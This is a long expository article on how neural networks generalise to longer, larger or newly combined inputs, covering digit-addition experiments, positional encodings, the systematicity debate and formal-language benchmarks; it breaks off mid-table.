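# Length, size and compositional generalisation in neural networks

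## What it means to test a model beyond its training data

Length generalisation, size generalisation and compositional generalisation describe how well a neural network performs on inputs that differ from its training examples in a planned way. The inputs are, respectively, longer sequences, larger graphs and new arrangements of familiar parts. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. A network trained on addition can score almost perfectly on new sums of the same length as those in its training data, yet fail on sums with twice as many digits. Engineers want to know whether a system that worked on small cases will work on large ones. For theorists, the failures bear on an older dispute over whether networks learn procedures or only the regularities of their training data.

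### Why a good test score may not carry over

The training distribution describes which examples can appear in the training data and how often. For instance, a script might generate addition problems with numbers of 1 to 16 digits, each length equally often. In an ordinary held-out test, a researcher sets some of those problems aside, trains the network on the rest and measures its accuracy on the ones set aside. These test problems are new to the network but come from the same script. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses inputs that the script would produce rarely or never, such as problems with 32-digit numbers, or 9,999,999,999,999,999 + 1, where a carry runs through every column. The split is the rule that assigns examples to training or testing.

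If 10,000 held-out test problems come independently from the training distribution, a model's measured accuracy will be within about one percentage point of its true average 19 times out of 20. This statistical guarantee covers only the average over that distribution. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) points out that if training stops at 16 digits, the guarantee does not apply to a 100-digit input, because the training distribution could not produce one.

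More training data of the same kind does not ensure that a network will generalise to longer inputs. If all the training and held-out examples have at most 16 digits, they fit both a program that adds correctly at every length and one that adds correctly up to 16 digits and prints zero after that. Since the examples don't distinguish the two programs, something else must lead a network to learn the first, such as its architecture, the format of the data or the way training searches for weights.

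In *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, Ahuja and Mansouri (2024) note that older theory about shifts in test data mostly assumes test inputs that could also have appeared in training. They give a simple example where this assumption fails. A network learns to multiply two numbers between 0 and 1 from training pairs that all fall inside a diamond centred on (0.5, 0.5). The pairs include 0.9 as a first factor and as a second factor, but never as both at once. Asking the network for 0.9 × 0.9 tests compositional generalisation, while asking for a product of three numbers tests length generalisation.

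Ahuja and Mansouri define success at length or compositional generalisation as zero error. They prove that several kinds of network achieve it if their capacity is limited and they are trained on unlimited, sufficiently diverse data. Real experiments meet none of these conditions exactly. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) derived the first bounds on how long training sequences must be for transformers, the networks behind most language models, to handle longer sequences correctly.

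Testing a model beyond its training data requires knowing what those data were. Experimenters who train a small network from scratch know this because they wrote the data themselves. Large pretrained language models are trained on so much text that outsiders can seldom be sure a supposedly new input is new. For this reason, An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, trained small models from scratch. Their findings may not hold for large models, and they don't claim that they do.

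### Four directions of change

Length is the simplest to vary. A network trains on sums of up to 16 digits and is then tested on sums of 32. For structured objects such as graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges, the equivalent is size. A network learns to find shortest routes on maps of 16 towns and is then tested on a map of 64. The same difficulty arises when the number of objects in a scene changes. Lin, Bouneffouf and Rish (2023), in *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications*, describe work on simulated robots that had to move a particular cube from a set to a goal position. Existing methods performed poorly when the number of cubes changed.

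A test can combine familiar parts in a new way without being longer or larger than the training examples. Lake and Baroni, in *Generalization without Systematicity*, give the example of a person who learns an invented verb, "dax", and immediately understands "dax twice". A network passes the corresponding test if it interprets "dax twice" correctly after seeing "dax" only by itself and "twice" only with other verbs.

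Finally, the symbols themselves may be unfamiliar. A network that can simplify x + x may fail on q + q if q never appeared in training. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses four-letter strings to separate this case from recombination. For a model trained on APPL, PALP rearranges letters it has seen, whereas APPY contains a letter it has not. The paper also distinguishes the length of an input's text from the number of reasoning steps it requires. Many published tests change both at once, so it is unclear which change caused a low score.

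### Productivity and systematicity

Philosophers named two of these abilities, productivity and systematicity, long before anyone could test modern networks for them. Productivity is the capacity to handle ever longer or deeper expressions, without limit. Systematicity is the capacity to recombine familiar parts, so that anyone who understands some expressions also understands others of the same length made of the same parts. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used both abilities to argue that the mind is not a neural network at the level of thought.

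The productivity argument starts from the claim that knowing a language lets a person form an unbounded number of sentences, much as knowing how to add lets them work out an unbounded number of sums. A conventional computer can have this property because its program is separate from its memory, so the same program can handle longer inputs when the machine is given more memory. By contrast, adding units to a network to expand its memory changes its connections and therefore the machine itself.

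Defenders of networks replied that people are not so productive either, and pointed to sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such failures reflect limited memory and attention, since people often do better with more time or a pencil and paper. They conceded that the productivity argument rests on an idealisation that an opponent may reject.

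The argument from systematicity does not need this idealisation. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book could easily know how to say one but not the other, because each entry can be learned separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that sentences, and the thoughts behind them, must be built from reusable parts.

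A network can have one of the two abilities without the other. A network that has learned to repeat a simple pattern forever is productive but recombines little, and one that handles every new pairing of known words may still fail on a longer sentence.

### The networks under test

The networks of 1988 were small. Later experiments mostly use a few standard designs.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary, called its state, from each item to the next. It applies the same update at every step, so the design sets no limit on sequence length, but information from early items has to be preserved through every later update. The LSTM is a common type of recurrent network with extra components for keeping information.

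A transformer processes all positions of a sequence together. A mechanism called attention gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. Attention has no built-in order, so designers usually add a positional encoding, a signal that marks where each item is in the sequence. An input longer than those used in training may then contain positions that never occurred in training.

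In a graph neural network (GNN), each node keeps its own state and repeatedly updates it from the states of its neighbours. Each round of updates moves information one edge further, so a larger graph may need more rounds than the training graphs did.

Chain of thought is a way of using a language model rather than a model design. The model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and each step becomes input for the next, so a longer problem can receive more computation. This can make a considerable difference to length generalisation. In the experiments of *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), models that answered directly lost accuracy quickly beyond their training range, while models that wrote reasoning traces stayed accurate.

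### Five tests of compositionality

By the late 2010s researchers were reporting both successes and failures at "compositionality", partly because they meant different things by it. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) separated five meanings in *Compositionality decomposed* and built a test for each. Their models took nested string-editing instructions as input and produced the resulting string. For example, "repeat A B C" becomes A B C A B C, and "echo remove_first D K , E F" becomes E F F, because remove_first drops D K and echo doubles the last letter.

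The systematicity test left four pairs of adjacent functions out of the training data. For instance, "swap" was never directly followed by "repeat" in training, though each function appeared often in other combinations. The productivity test used training inputs with up to eight functions and test inputs with nine or more. An LSTM, a transformer and a convolutional network, which processes the input in short overlapping stretches, were each trained from scratch on roughly 80,000 to 85,000 examples. The table gives the share of outputs that were entirely correct.

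| Test | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out examples | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Unseen pairs of functions | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| More functions than in training | 30% | 31% | 50% |

The result in the middle row surprised Hupkes and colleagues, since the ordinary test already requires a good deal of recombination. They suggest that the models may learn frequent pairs of functions as single chunks, which would not help with pairs missing from the training data.

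The other three tests concern how a model treats the parts. Substitutivity means that swapping a word for a synonym leaves the output unchanged. The transformer's output stayed the same 98% of the time when both words were equally common in training, and 90% when the synonym had appeared only in the simplest inputs. This test comes closest to the problem of unfamiliar symbols. Localism means that a model gives the same output for a whole expression as it does when made to work out the innermost part first and build outwards. No model's two outputs matched more than 59% of the time. To test overgeneralisation, Hupkes and colleagues planted exceptions in the training data and observed whether a model applied the general rule to them anyway, as children do when they say "goed".

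Hupkes and colleagues did not tune the three networks for the task and warned against using the scores to judge the architectures. Later taxonomies of generalisation research add further dimensions, and *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) applied four of the tests to neural and quantum models.

### Scores, curves and factors

The percentages in the table are exact-match scores, which count an answer as correct only if every token is right. A token is the unit a model reads and writes, such as a digit or a word. Per-token accuracy gives partial credit instead. A 100-digit answer with one wrong digit scores 99% on per-token accuracy and zero on exact match.

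In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) examined the mistakes transformers made on 100-digit addition. Excluding two runs that failed almost completely, more than 90% of the mistakes were errors in a single digit. Exact match alone would not distinguish such a model from one that writes gibberish. Partial credit also has problems. On a word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that a partial-credit measure, which counts the edits needed to correct an answer, tracked exact match poorly.

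A single score also doesn't show where failure begins, so researchers plot accuracy against length or size. The extrapolation factor summarises this curve as the largest size at which the model still meets a stated accuracy, divided by the largest size in training. Zhou and colleagues trained on sums of up to 40 digits and reached over 98% exact match at 100 digits, a factor of 2.5. Wei reports that a network that repeatedly applies one local rule added perfectly at 1,000,000 digits after training on 16, a factor of 62,500.

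The factor of 2.5 comes from the best of ten runs. Runs that differed only in their random starting weights all scored perfectly within the training range, but their scores varied widely beyond it. The factor can also change for the same method depending on the training lengths. It fell to 1.25 when Zhou and colleagues trained on at most 20 digits.

The extrapolation factor depends just as much on the accuracy required. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026), a change to the network raised mean accuracy from 60% to about 85% at ten times the training length. Only the changed network has a factor of ten if the required accuracy is 80%, and neither does if it is 90%. Some papers also use the term differently. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) uses it for the ratio of test length to training length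 chosen for the experiment, which was three.

### When every step can go wrong

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then pⁿ. With p = 0.99, it is about 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100. Accuracy falls steeply even though the procedure and the error rate per step stay the same. A drop in accuracy on longer tasks therefore does not by itself show that a model lacks the procedure.

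The formula can also be solved for the length of task a model can manage. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the number of steps at which success drops to a level s as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy on each step. The chance of success falls to 50% after 69 steps at p = 0.99 and after 693 steps at p = 0.999. An improvement that would barely show on a test of single steps therefore makes the manageable task ten times longer.

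Wei rejects this charitable reading, arguing that when a rule has no exceptions, any accuracy below 100% proves that the model has learned something other than the rule. A child who understands addition, Wei argues, does not occasionally make 2 + 2 equal 5. This standard seems too strict, because the same child will make a mistake somewhere in a long enough column of figures, and Wei would have to conclude that the child cannot add. Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguish what a person knows from what limited resources let the person carry out, and this distinction applies to networks too. But it can be used to excuse any failure unless someone checks the error rates.

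Measured success rates can be higher or lower than a formula that assumes constant accuracy per step predicts. Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a supplied list, answering without written reasoning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, 86% of runs would still be free of errors after 15 turns, but even the best model fell below 50% by then because accuracy per turn dropped as the task went on. Errors already in the transcript made new ones more likely.

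*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found the opposite on chains of 20 dependent requests to software services, where GPT-5.5 did better than its accuracy on single segments predicts. It passed single segments 94.9% of the time. Raising that rate to the 20th power predicts about 35% success on full chains, but the model completed 72.7%. Some of the gap comes from the grading, which ignores certain earlier errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this formula fails when a model recovers from errors or when steps depend on each other, and that correlated errors require a different formula.

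The baseline is still useful for ruling out explanations. A model that gets each digit right 99.9% of the time should get 96% of 40-digit sums and 90% of 100-digit sums completely right. If it gets only 5% of 100-digit sums right, a constant error rate per digit cannot be the reason, and something must have changed beyond the training range.

A more direct check is to train two models, only one of them on data that includes long examples, and compare them on the same long inputs. Hupkes and colleagues did this with their string-editing task, keeping the amount of training data roughly equal. The transformer trained without long examples did worse at every number of functions, so the lack of long examples accounts for part of its failure. The LSTM and the convolutional network scored about as badly on inputs with many functions whether or not their training data included such inputs, which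 suggests that these inputs were hard for them in either case.

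## Adding and multiplying numbers with more digits

Most experiments on length generalisation use addition. A script can generate and mark sums of any length, and the method taught in school works for numbers of any size. The standard test measures exact-match accuracy on sums of numbers with more digits than any in training. The network is usually a small transformer trained from scratch, with each digit as a separate token.

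A script that picked evenly among the whole numbers with up to 30 digits would rarely produce a short sum, because nine in ten of those numbers have exactly 30 digits. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) instead choose the number of digits first, with every length equally likely, and then a number of that length. They took this method from Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), who also reported early on that transformers struggle with sums longer than those in training. Anil and colleagues (2022) added evidence that larger models alone might not fix the problem. Four methods from 2023 reached extrapolation factors of only 1.0 to 1.5, according to Zhou and colleagues, whose own factor of 2.5 was then the record for transformers.

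### Writing the lowest digit first

A language model writes its answer from left to right and cannot go back to change a digit. In 653 + 049 = 0702, zeros are added to give both numbers three digits and the answer four. In the usual order, the model writes the 0 and must then choose between 6 and 7 for the hundreds. The digits in that column add up to 6, but the correct digit is 7 because 3 + 9 = 12 carries 1 into the tens, and 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 carries 1 into the hundreds. The model therefore has to work through every column before it writes the 7, and a longer sum has more columns.

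Many experiments reverse the answer so that the ones digit comes first and the model writes 2070. The model can then compute each digit from only the two digits in that column and one carry.

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 3 + 9 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 6 + 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Thousands | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The carry never appears in the text, but the model can work it out from the previous column's two digits and its answer digit. For example, if the tens digits are 5 and 4 and the answer digit is 0, a 1 must have come from the ones, so the total was 10 and a 1 carries to the hundreds. Each new answer digit therefore depends on at most five others, two from its own column and three from the previous one. Cho and colleagues found that in a small trained transformer, one part of the attention picked out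 the two digits to add and another picked out the three that reveal the carry.

The model must still find the right five digits among hundreds. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on 10-digit sums, which failed at 11 digits, often added digits next to the ones they should have added. On longer sums, mistakes were about as common without a carry as with one, so carrying was evidently not the main obstacle.

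### Why unseen positions break a transformer

A transformer relies on its positional encoding to find the right digits. An absolute encoding gives each place in the sequence its own vector, a list of numbers that the network combines with the token at that place. In the common learned version, training sets these vectors. A 16-digit sum takes up 51 places: two 16-digit numbers, a plus sign, an equals sign and a 17-digit answer. A 32-digit sum takes up 99. Training on sums of up to 16 digits never adjusts the vectors for places 52 to 99, so they keep their random starting values. On longer sums, the rest of the network therefore receives input unlike anything in training.

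Relative encodings use the distance between two tokens instead of their positions. Longer numbers then no longer create unseen positions, but they still create unseen distances. Matching digits in two n-digit numbers are n + 1 positions apart, so a model trained on up to 16 digits never has to link matching digits of the two numbers more than 17 positions apart. At 32 digits, the distance is 33.

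Some relative encodings are designed to cope with this. ALiBi lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to their distance, a rule that applies at any length. FIRE rescales the distance so that it stays between 0 and 1 however long the sum is. When the token at position i attends to position j, FIRE computes log(c(i − j) + 1) / log(ci + 1), where c is learned, and a small network turns the result into an adjustment to the attention score. Near the start of the sequence, a learned minimum replaces i in the denominator.

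Rotary encodings, which many large language models use, rotate each token's attention vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on the difference between their angles. Inputs longer than those in training include differences that training didn't cover. Zhou and colleagues point out that methods that stretch the rotations for long documents don't necessarily help with arithmetic.

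A transformer can also be trained without a positional encoding. In a standard language model, each token can attend only to earlier ones, which lets the network infer some information about their order. Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023) found that models without an encoding did better on simple algorithmic tasks than models with specialised encodings. However, Cho and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer without positional information gives the same first answer token when the input digits are rearranged, and calculated that it can get at most 0.13% of 5-digit sums right.

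Randomised encodings, which Ruoss and colleagues introduced in 2023, change the training instead. For each training example, the method draws increasing position numbers from a range longer than any test input, so a short sum might have positions 4, 9, 17 and so on. The network has then already seen every position number in a long test sum during training.

Longer inputs usually contain both positions and distances that a model did not see in training, but new distances can cause failure even when every position is familiar. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) kept the input at 256 tokens and varied only how far back a model had to look to copy ten tokens. The models trained on gaps of 15 to 25. All of them did well within that range, but outside it those with rotary encoding did worst and those with no positional encoding did best.

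The ranking was different on addition. Zhou and colleagues trained models on 1 to 40 digits and compared the best of ten runs for each encoding. Models using FIRE were nearly perfect up to 100 digits, while those using rotary encoding, a logarithmic relative encoding called KerpleLog, or no position encoding all deteriorated visibly beyond 60. Randomised positions helped FIRE considerably and made KerpleLog much worse. The best encoding therefore depends on the task, and a result for one combination of encoding and data format is weak evidence about another.

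### Labels for place value

Zhou and colleagues also gave every model in that comparison index hints, which are letters that mark digits with the same place value, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. Without the hints, every encoding failed beyond 40 digits, and two of them did poorly even at 40. The hints work, but they double the length of the text, and the model has to write them in its answer too.

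Two methods from May 2024 put this information in the positional encoding instead of the text. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) write each number with its lowest digit first and use labels called Abacus embeddings to mark each digit's place in its number. Every ones digit gets label 1, every tens digit gets label 2, and so on. During training, the labels start at a random value between 1 and 100, shared by all numbers in a batch, so that sums of up to 20 digits use labels up to about 120. At test time, they start at 1.

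Position coupling, the method of Cho and colleagues, follows the same principle. In 653 + 049, with a starting value of 6, the digits of each number get labels 6, 7 and 8. The digits of the answer, written in reverse as 2070, get 8, 7, 6 and 5. The 3, 9 and 2 in the ones column therefore share label 8. The model can find the digits for a column by matching labels, without counting places or measuring distances.

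| Method | Longest sums in training | Longest sums reached | Factor | Runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE, randomised positions and index hints (Zhou and colleagues) | 40 digits | 100 digits | 2.5 | Best of 10 |
| Abacus embeddings (McLeish and colleagues) | 20 digits | 120 digits | 6 | Mean of 3 |
| Position coupling (Cho and colleagues) | 10 digits | 70 digits | 7 | Median of 8 |
| Position coupling (Cho and colleagues) | 30 digits | 200 digits | 6.7 | Median of 8 |

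The factors in the table are not strictly comparable, because they are based on different accuracy requirements and different choices of runs. For a direct comparison, Cho and colleagues trained their own version of index hints on up to 30 digits. It worked no further than 50 digits and failed completely from 70. Models with no positional encoding, or with absolute positions starting from a random number, did worse. The way models were selected favours position coupling. From each training run, Cho and colleagues kept the version of the model that did best on a separate set of 200-digit sums, so long sums influenced which version was tested, even though none were used in training.

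Both methods also have a maximum length, because a label that never occurred in training is as useless as an unseen position. The 200-digit limit in the table is the longest number that the labels allowed. The factor also changes as training sums get longer. In a larger experiment with position coupling, training on sums of up to 160 digits allowed the model to add numbers of up to 500 digits, a factor of about 3.

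The network's design also has some effect. McLeish and colleagues raised average accuracy beyond the training range from 92.9% to 99.1% by feeding the input back in at every layer and running the same block of layers more than once. With position coupling, models of one to five layers did about equally well, and a six-layer model did slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suspect that the extra depth lets the model learn shortcuts that work only at training lengths. They also proved that a one-layer transformer with coupled positions and vectors of d numbers can add numbers of up to 2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, which is 1,022 digits for d = 37. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

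Place-value labels build in a fact about arithmetic, so they help only where that fact is relevant. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, models with Abacus embeddings, which provide these labels, were more accurate than models with FIRE (69% versus 55%). They were less accurate than the FIRE models when the lists grew to 30 numbers (10% versus 21%).

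Multiplication is harder, because each digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of digits. Dziri and colleagues found in 2023 that it remained difficult for GPT-3 even after extra training on the task. Models with Abacus embeddings multiplied two numbers of up to 15 digits each almost perfectly, but those lengths were within the training range. With position coupling, models with at least two layers could multiply longer numbers than those in training when the second factor stayed at two digits. A one-layer model could not fit even the training data.

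### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Two runs of the same method can produce very different results. Zhou and colleagues did ten runs that differed only in their starting weights. Accuracy was similar across the runs up to 40 digits but not beyond, and on longer sums it also rose and fell during training. Another 15 runs, which combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders, showed that data order also affects accuracy. According to McLeish and colleagues, the results ranged from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90. In 2022, Anil and colleagues had noticed a similar spread on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, although every run did poorly on longer inputs.

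Ten runs are too few to show how accuracy is distributed across runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The digits were reversed and marked with index hints. At many model sizes, runs had either high or low accuracy, with few in between.

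When some runs succeed and others fail, the average score describes neither group. If six of ten runs score 100% and four score 0%, the mean is 60%, a score that no run achieved. The median and the best score are both 100%, so neither reflects the four failures. Cho and colleagues report the median of eight runs, which would stay high even if three of them failed completely. It is more informative to report the share of runs that succeed and how well those runs do.

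Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20%. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model at each size could easily mistake this jump for a sudden new ability. There was still a real minimum size. One-layer models were perfect on training lengths but never generalised to longer sums, no matter how wide they were.

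The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any single token, which suggests that the split is not just a result of how strict exact match is. They also found a split among 80 copies of a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting each copy's last attention layer and output layer and training it further on a mixture with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near zero because they had not relearned the answer format, while the others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B did not split on the same mixture. Resetting only the top layers takes less compute than training a model from scratch, but it gives weaker evidence of how much full training runs would differ.

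### Borrowing length from a related task

A model can learn to add longer numbers than it saw in addition training if it also trains on a related task at the longer length. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on reversed addition up to 16 digits and on two simpler tasks up to 32 digits: adding each column while ignoring carries, and marking where carries occur. Models trained only on addition failed soon after 16 digits. With the two extra tasks, the best runs added accurately up to about 32 digits. Training on subtraction up to 32 digits had a similar effect.

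The benefit must depend on the tasks sharing something more than long inputs, because it disappeared when Cai and colleagues replaced the related tasks with one that had the same format but only required copying the first number. In the arithmetic experiments, when the transfer worked, addition also came to rely on the same parts of the network's attention as its partner task. This is a correlation, and Cai and colleagues offer no theory to predict which pairs of tasks will help each other.

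Transfer from the partner tasks extends addition to their training length but does not produce a procedure that works at any length. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, a range that no task had reached in training. Between 17 and 32 digits, it varied across the five seeds and fluctuated during training. The transfer was strongest when the training lengths for addition and the partner task were within a factor of two of each other.

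The effect of a longer companion task also depends on the position encoding. Cai and colleagues saw more transfer with rotary encoding than with none. Nevermann and Gros paired two copying tasks with different gaps. With rotary encoding, the second task mostly worsened performance outside the training range. With ALiBi or no encoding, it often helped at moderately longer gaps and hurt at much longer ones. The two studies differ in their tasks and in what they lengthen, so neither refutes the other, but adding a longer companion task does not reliably improve length generalisation.

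Pretraining can also help. Cai and colleagues took versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from different points in its pretraining and trained each one on reversed addition. The original model could hardly do the task. Versions with more pretraining on ordinary text and code generalised better to longer sums.

### Training on every step

The results on the longest numbers come from systems that train on every step of a worked solution and keep the numbers in an external memory. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) studied state space models, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size, much as recurrent networks do. They proved that such a model cannot add arbitrarily long numbers by itself. If its memory can be in only S different states when it starts its answer, it can reliably produce at most S different answers,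 and sums of long enough numbers have more than S possible answers. Writing out intermediate steps first does not remove the limit.

Malach and colleagues got round this by giving the model pointers into the text. It can move a pointer one token left or right and read the token there, so it never has to remember a whole number. The training data show every pointer movement, column sum and carry in the school method. Mamba, a state space model, trained on sums of up to 5 digits and then perfectly added 1,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. For multiplication, it trained on first factors of up to 10 digits and then multiplied perfectly with first factors of 1,000 digits, but the second factor had only one or two digits in both training and testing.

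Detailed training data alone did not produce this result. Transformers trained on the same worked solutions did not generalise to longer sums, and the best of them got 79% of multiplications right at 20 digits. Mamba without the pointers did badly even on 5-digit sums when it had to predict what the pointers would have read. It got every 5-digit sum right when it could send the whole sum to a calculator in a single command, but it hardly worked on longer sums because it still had to copy both numbers through its fixed-size memory.

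The main scores are the better of two seeds after a search over training settings, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. Five separate multiplication runs give some idea of reliability. When the first factor had at most 5 or 10 digits in training, results beyond the training range varied between runs. When it had up to 20 digits and training lasted long enough, results became stable up to 1,000 digits.

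Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, multiplied long numbers with a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell repeatedly updates itself from its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 weights learned the update rule from binary numbers of 2 to 6 bits and then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error in every test. Training converged with all ten random seeds. The network was trained on the correct next state of the grid at each step. The grid starts with every product of two digits already filled in, so the network only has to learn how to line up and add these products. Five other networks, including a transformer and Mamba, learned the single step perfectly on the same grid but made errors when repeating it on larger grids.

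Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, took decimal addition and multiplication further than the state space models had. Their controller moves around a grid on which the problem is written. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell. Its state is a list of numbers h. When it reads symbol x, it multiplies h by a matrix learned for x. Two other matrices determine what it writes and where it moves.

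The controller learns from the recorded actions of a hand-written program that follows the school method. The recordings show every symbol the program reads and writes and every move it makes, but not its internal state, such as a carry it is holding. After training on 250 recordings of sums of at most 3 digits, the best controllers added 5,000-digit numbers. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up entirely of nines takes just over 50 million steps, all of which must be correct. After training on 10,000 recordings of products of numbers with at most 5 digits, the best controllers multiplied two 1,000-digit numbers.

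Success depended on the training schedule. Of nine schedules for each task, five reached the 5,000-digit limit for decimal addition and two reached the 1,000-digit limit for decimal multiplication. To pass, a controller had to solve ten random problems and every problem in which each number consisted of one digit repeated. In binary addition, all nine controllers passed the random problems at 5,000 digits, but four failed on repeated digits, so testing only random problems would have missed those failures.

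No finite set of tests can establish that a controller works at every length. Papazov and colleagues therefore extracted small discrete programs from trained controllers and proved that the programs correctly add and multiply numbers of any length. The proofs apply to the neural controllers only if the controllers' internal states keep following the extracted programs, as they did in tests.

Training a network on complete recordings of every short problem does not guarantee that it will learn the general method. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state controller for binary addition that reproduces every training-length recording but stops too early on longer sums. The correct program has 11 states. Several of their networks were large enough to learn the faulty controller, but most of these learned one that passed tests at 5,000 digits. Papazov and colleagues attribute this to the training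 process tending to favour general rules, and leave open where that tendency comes from and how far it can be relied on.

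## Parity, brackets and the theory of which sequence tasks extend

Addition combines several difficulties, such as finding the right digits and carrying. To separate them, theorists often study formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The task is to decide whether a given string belongs to the set. Majority, for example, contains every string of a's and b's with more a's than b's, while parity contains every string with an even number of a's. The string aabab is in majority but not parity, and abba is in parity but not majority.

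A person could solve either task by keeping a tally, and the order of the letters does not matter in either. Yet small transformers trained on short strings usually extend majority to longer strings and fail to extend parity. One relevant difference is that changing a single letter of a long string always changes the parity but rarely changes which letter is in the majority.

### Ranking tasks by the memory they need

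The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states. Parity is regular, because a machine can switch between "even" and "odd" each time it reads an a. Context-free languages also need a stack, a pile of symbols in which the machine can access only the top one. Context-sensitive languages need a tape as long as the input, and the machine can access every cell.

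Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether this ranking predicts length generalisation. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, most of which turn one string into another. The main designs were a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, a transformer, and recurrent networks with an added stack or tape. Training strings had 1 to 40 symbols, and test strings had 41 to 500. The table gives the average share of correct output tokens for the best of ten seeds. Guessing scores 20% on sorting and 50% on the other tasks.

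| Task | Memory needed | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | States only | 100% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse a string | Stack | 62% | 61% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Duplicate a string | Tape | 50% | 58% | 53% | 53% | 100% |
| Add binary numbers | Tape | 50% | 56% | 54% | 53% | 100% |
| Sort symbols | Tape | 28% | 99% | 92% | 78% | 71% |

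If a score of at least 90% counts as success, the plain recurrent network solved all four regular tasks but none of the context-free or context-sensitive ones. Adding a stack let the network solve three of the four context-free tasks, and adding a tape let it solve four of the seven context-sensitive tasks. No network could multiply binary numbers or compute square roots. The successful networks seemed to use their memory as a programmer would. To reverse a string, for example, the network with a stack pushed symbols onto it until the input ended and then popped them off.

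Transformers do not fit the ranking. They solved sorting, which is context-sensitive but only requires counting how often each symbol occurs, and they failed three of the four regular tasks. Their 52% on parity is a clear failure, since the scores give partial credit and come from the best seed. Delétang and colleagues suspect that transformers fail because longer strings produce unfamiliar positional encodings. That is plausible for reversing a string but cannot fully explain the failure on parity, where order is irrelevant. The 52% was also the best result from five encoding options, one of which was to use no positional encoding.

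### Programs that count

The Chomsky hierarchy describes machines that, unlike transformers, read one symbol at a time. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture, named after a version of RASP that restricts the use of positions. The conjecture is that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a short RASP-L program solves at every length. Their experiments supported it, but they did not prove it. They also had not fully formalised RASP-L, which made it hard to show that a task had no such program.

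*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems with C-RASP, a language that Yang and Chiang had designed around counting. Each line of a C-RASP program calculates a number or a truth value at every position in the string. A line can count the positions so far at which an earlier line is true. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, or combine truth values with "and" and "not". The program accepts the string if its last line is true at the last position.

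Majority can be written in one line as #a > #b, where #a and #b are the numbers of a's and b's up to the current position. Attention is well suited to this comparison. If a transformer gives equal weight to every position so far, the average it computes contains the proportions of a's and b's, and the letter with the larger count also has the larger proportion.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a program in which several lines work together. The program is for correctly matched brackets nested at most four deep, with a standing for an opening bracket and b for a closing one.

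| Line | Condition | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
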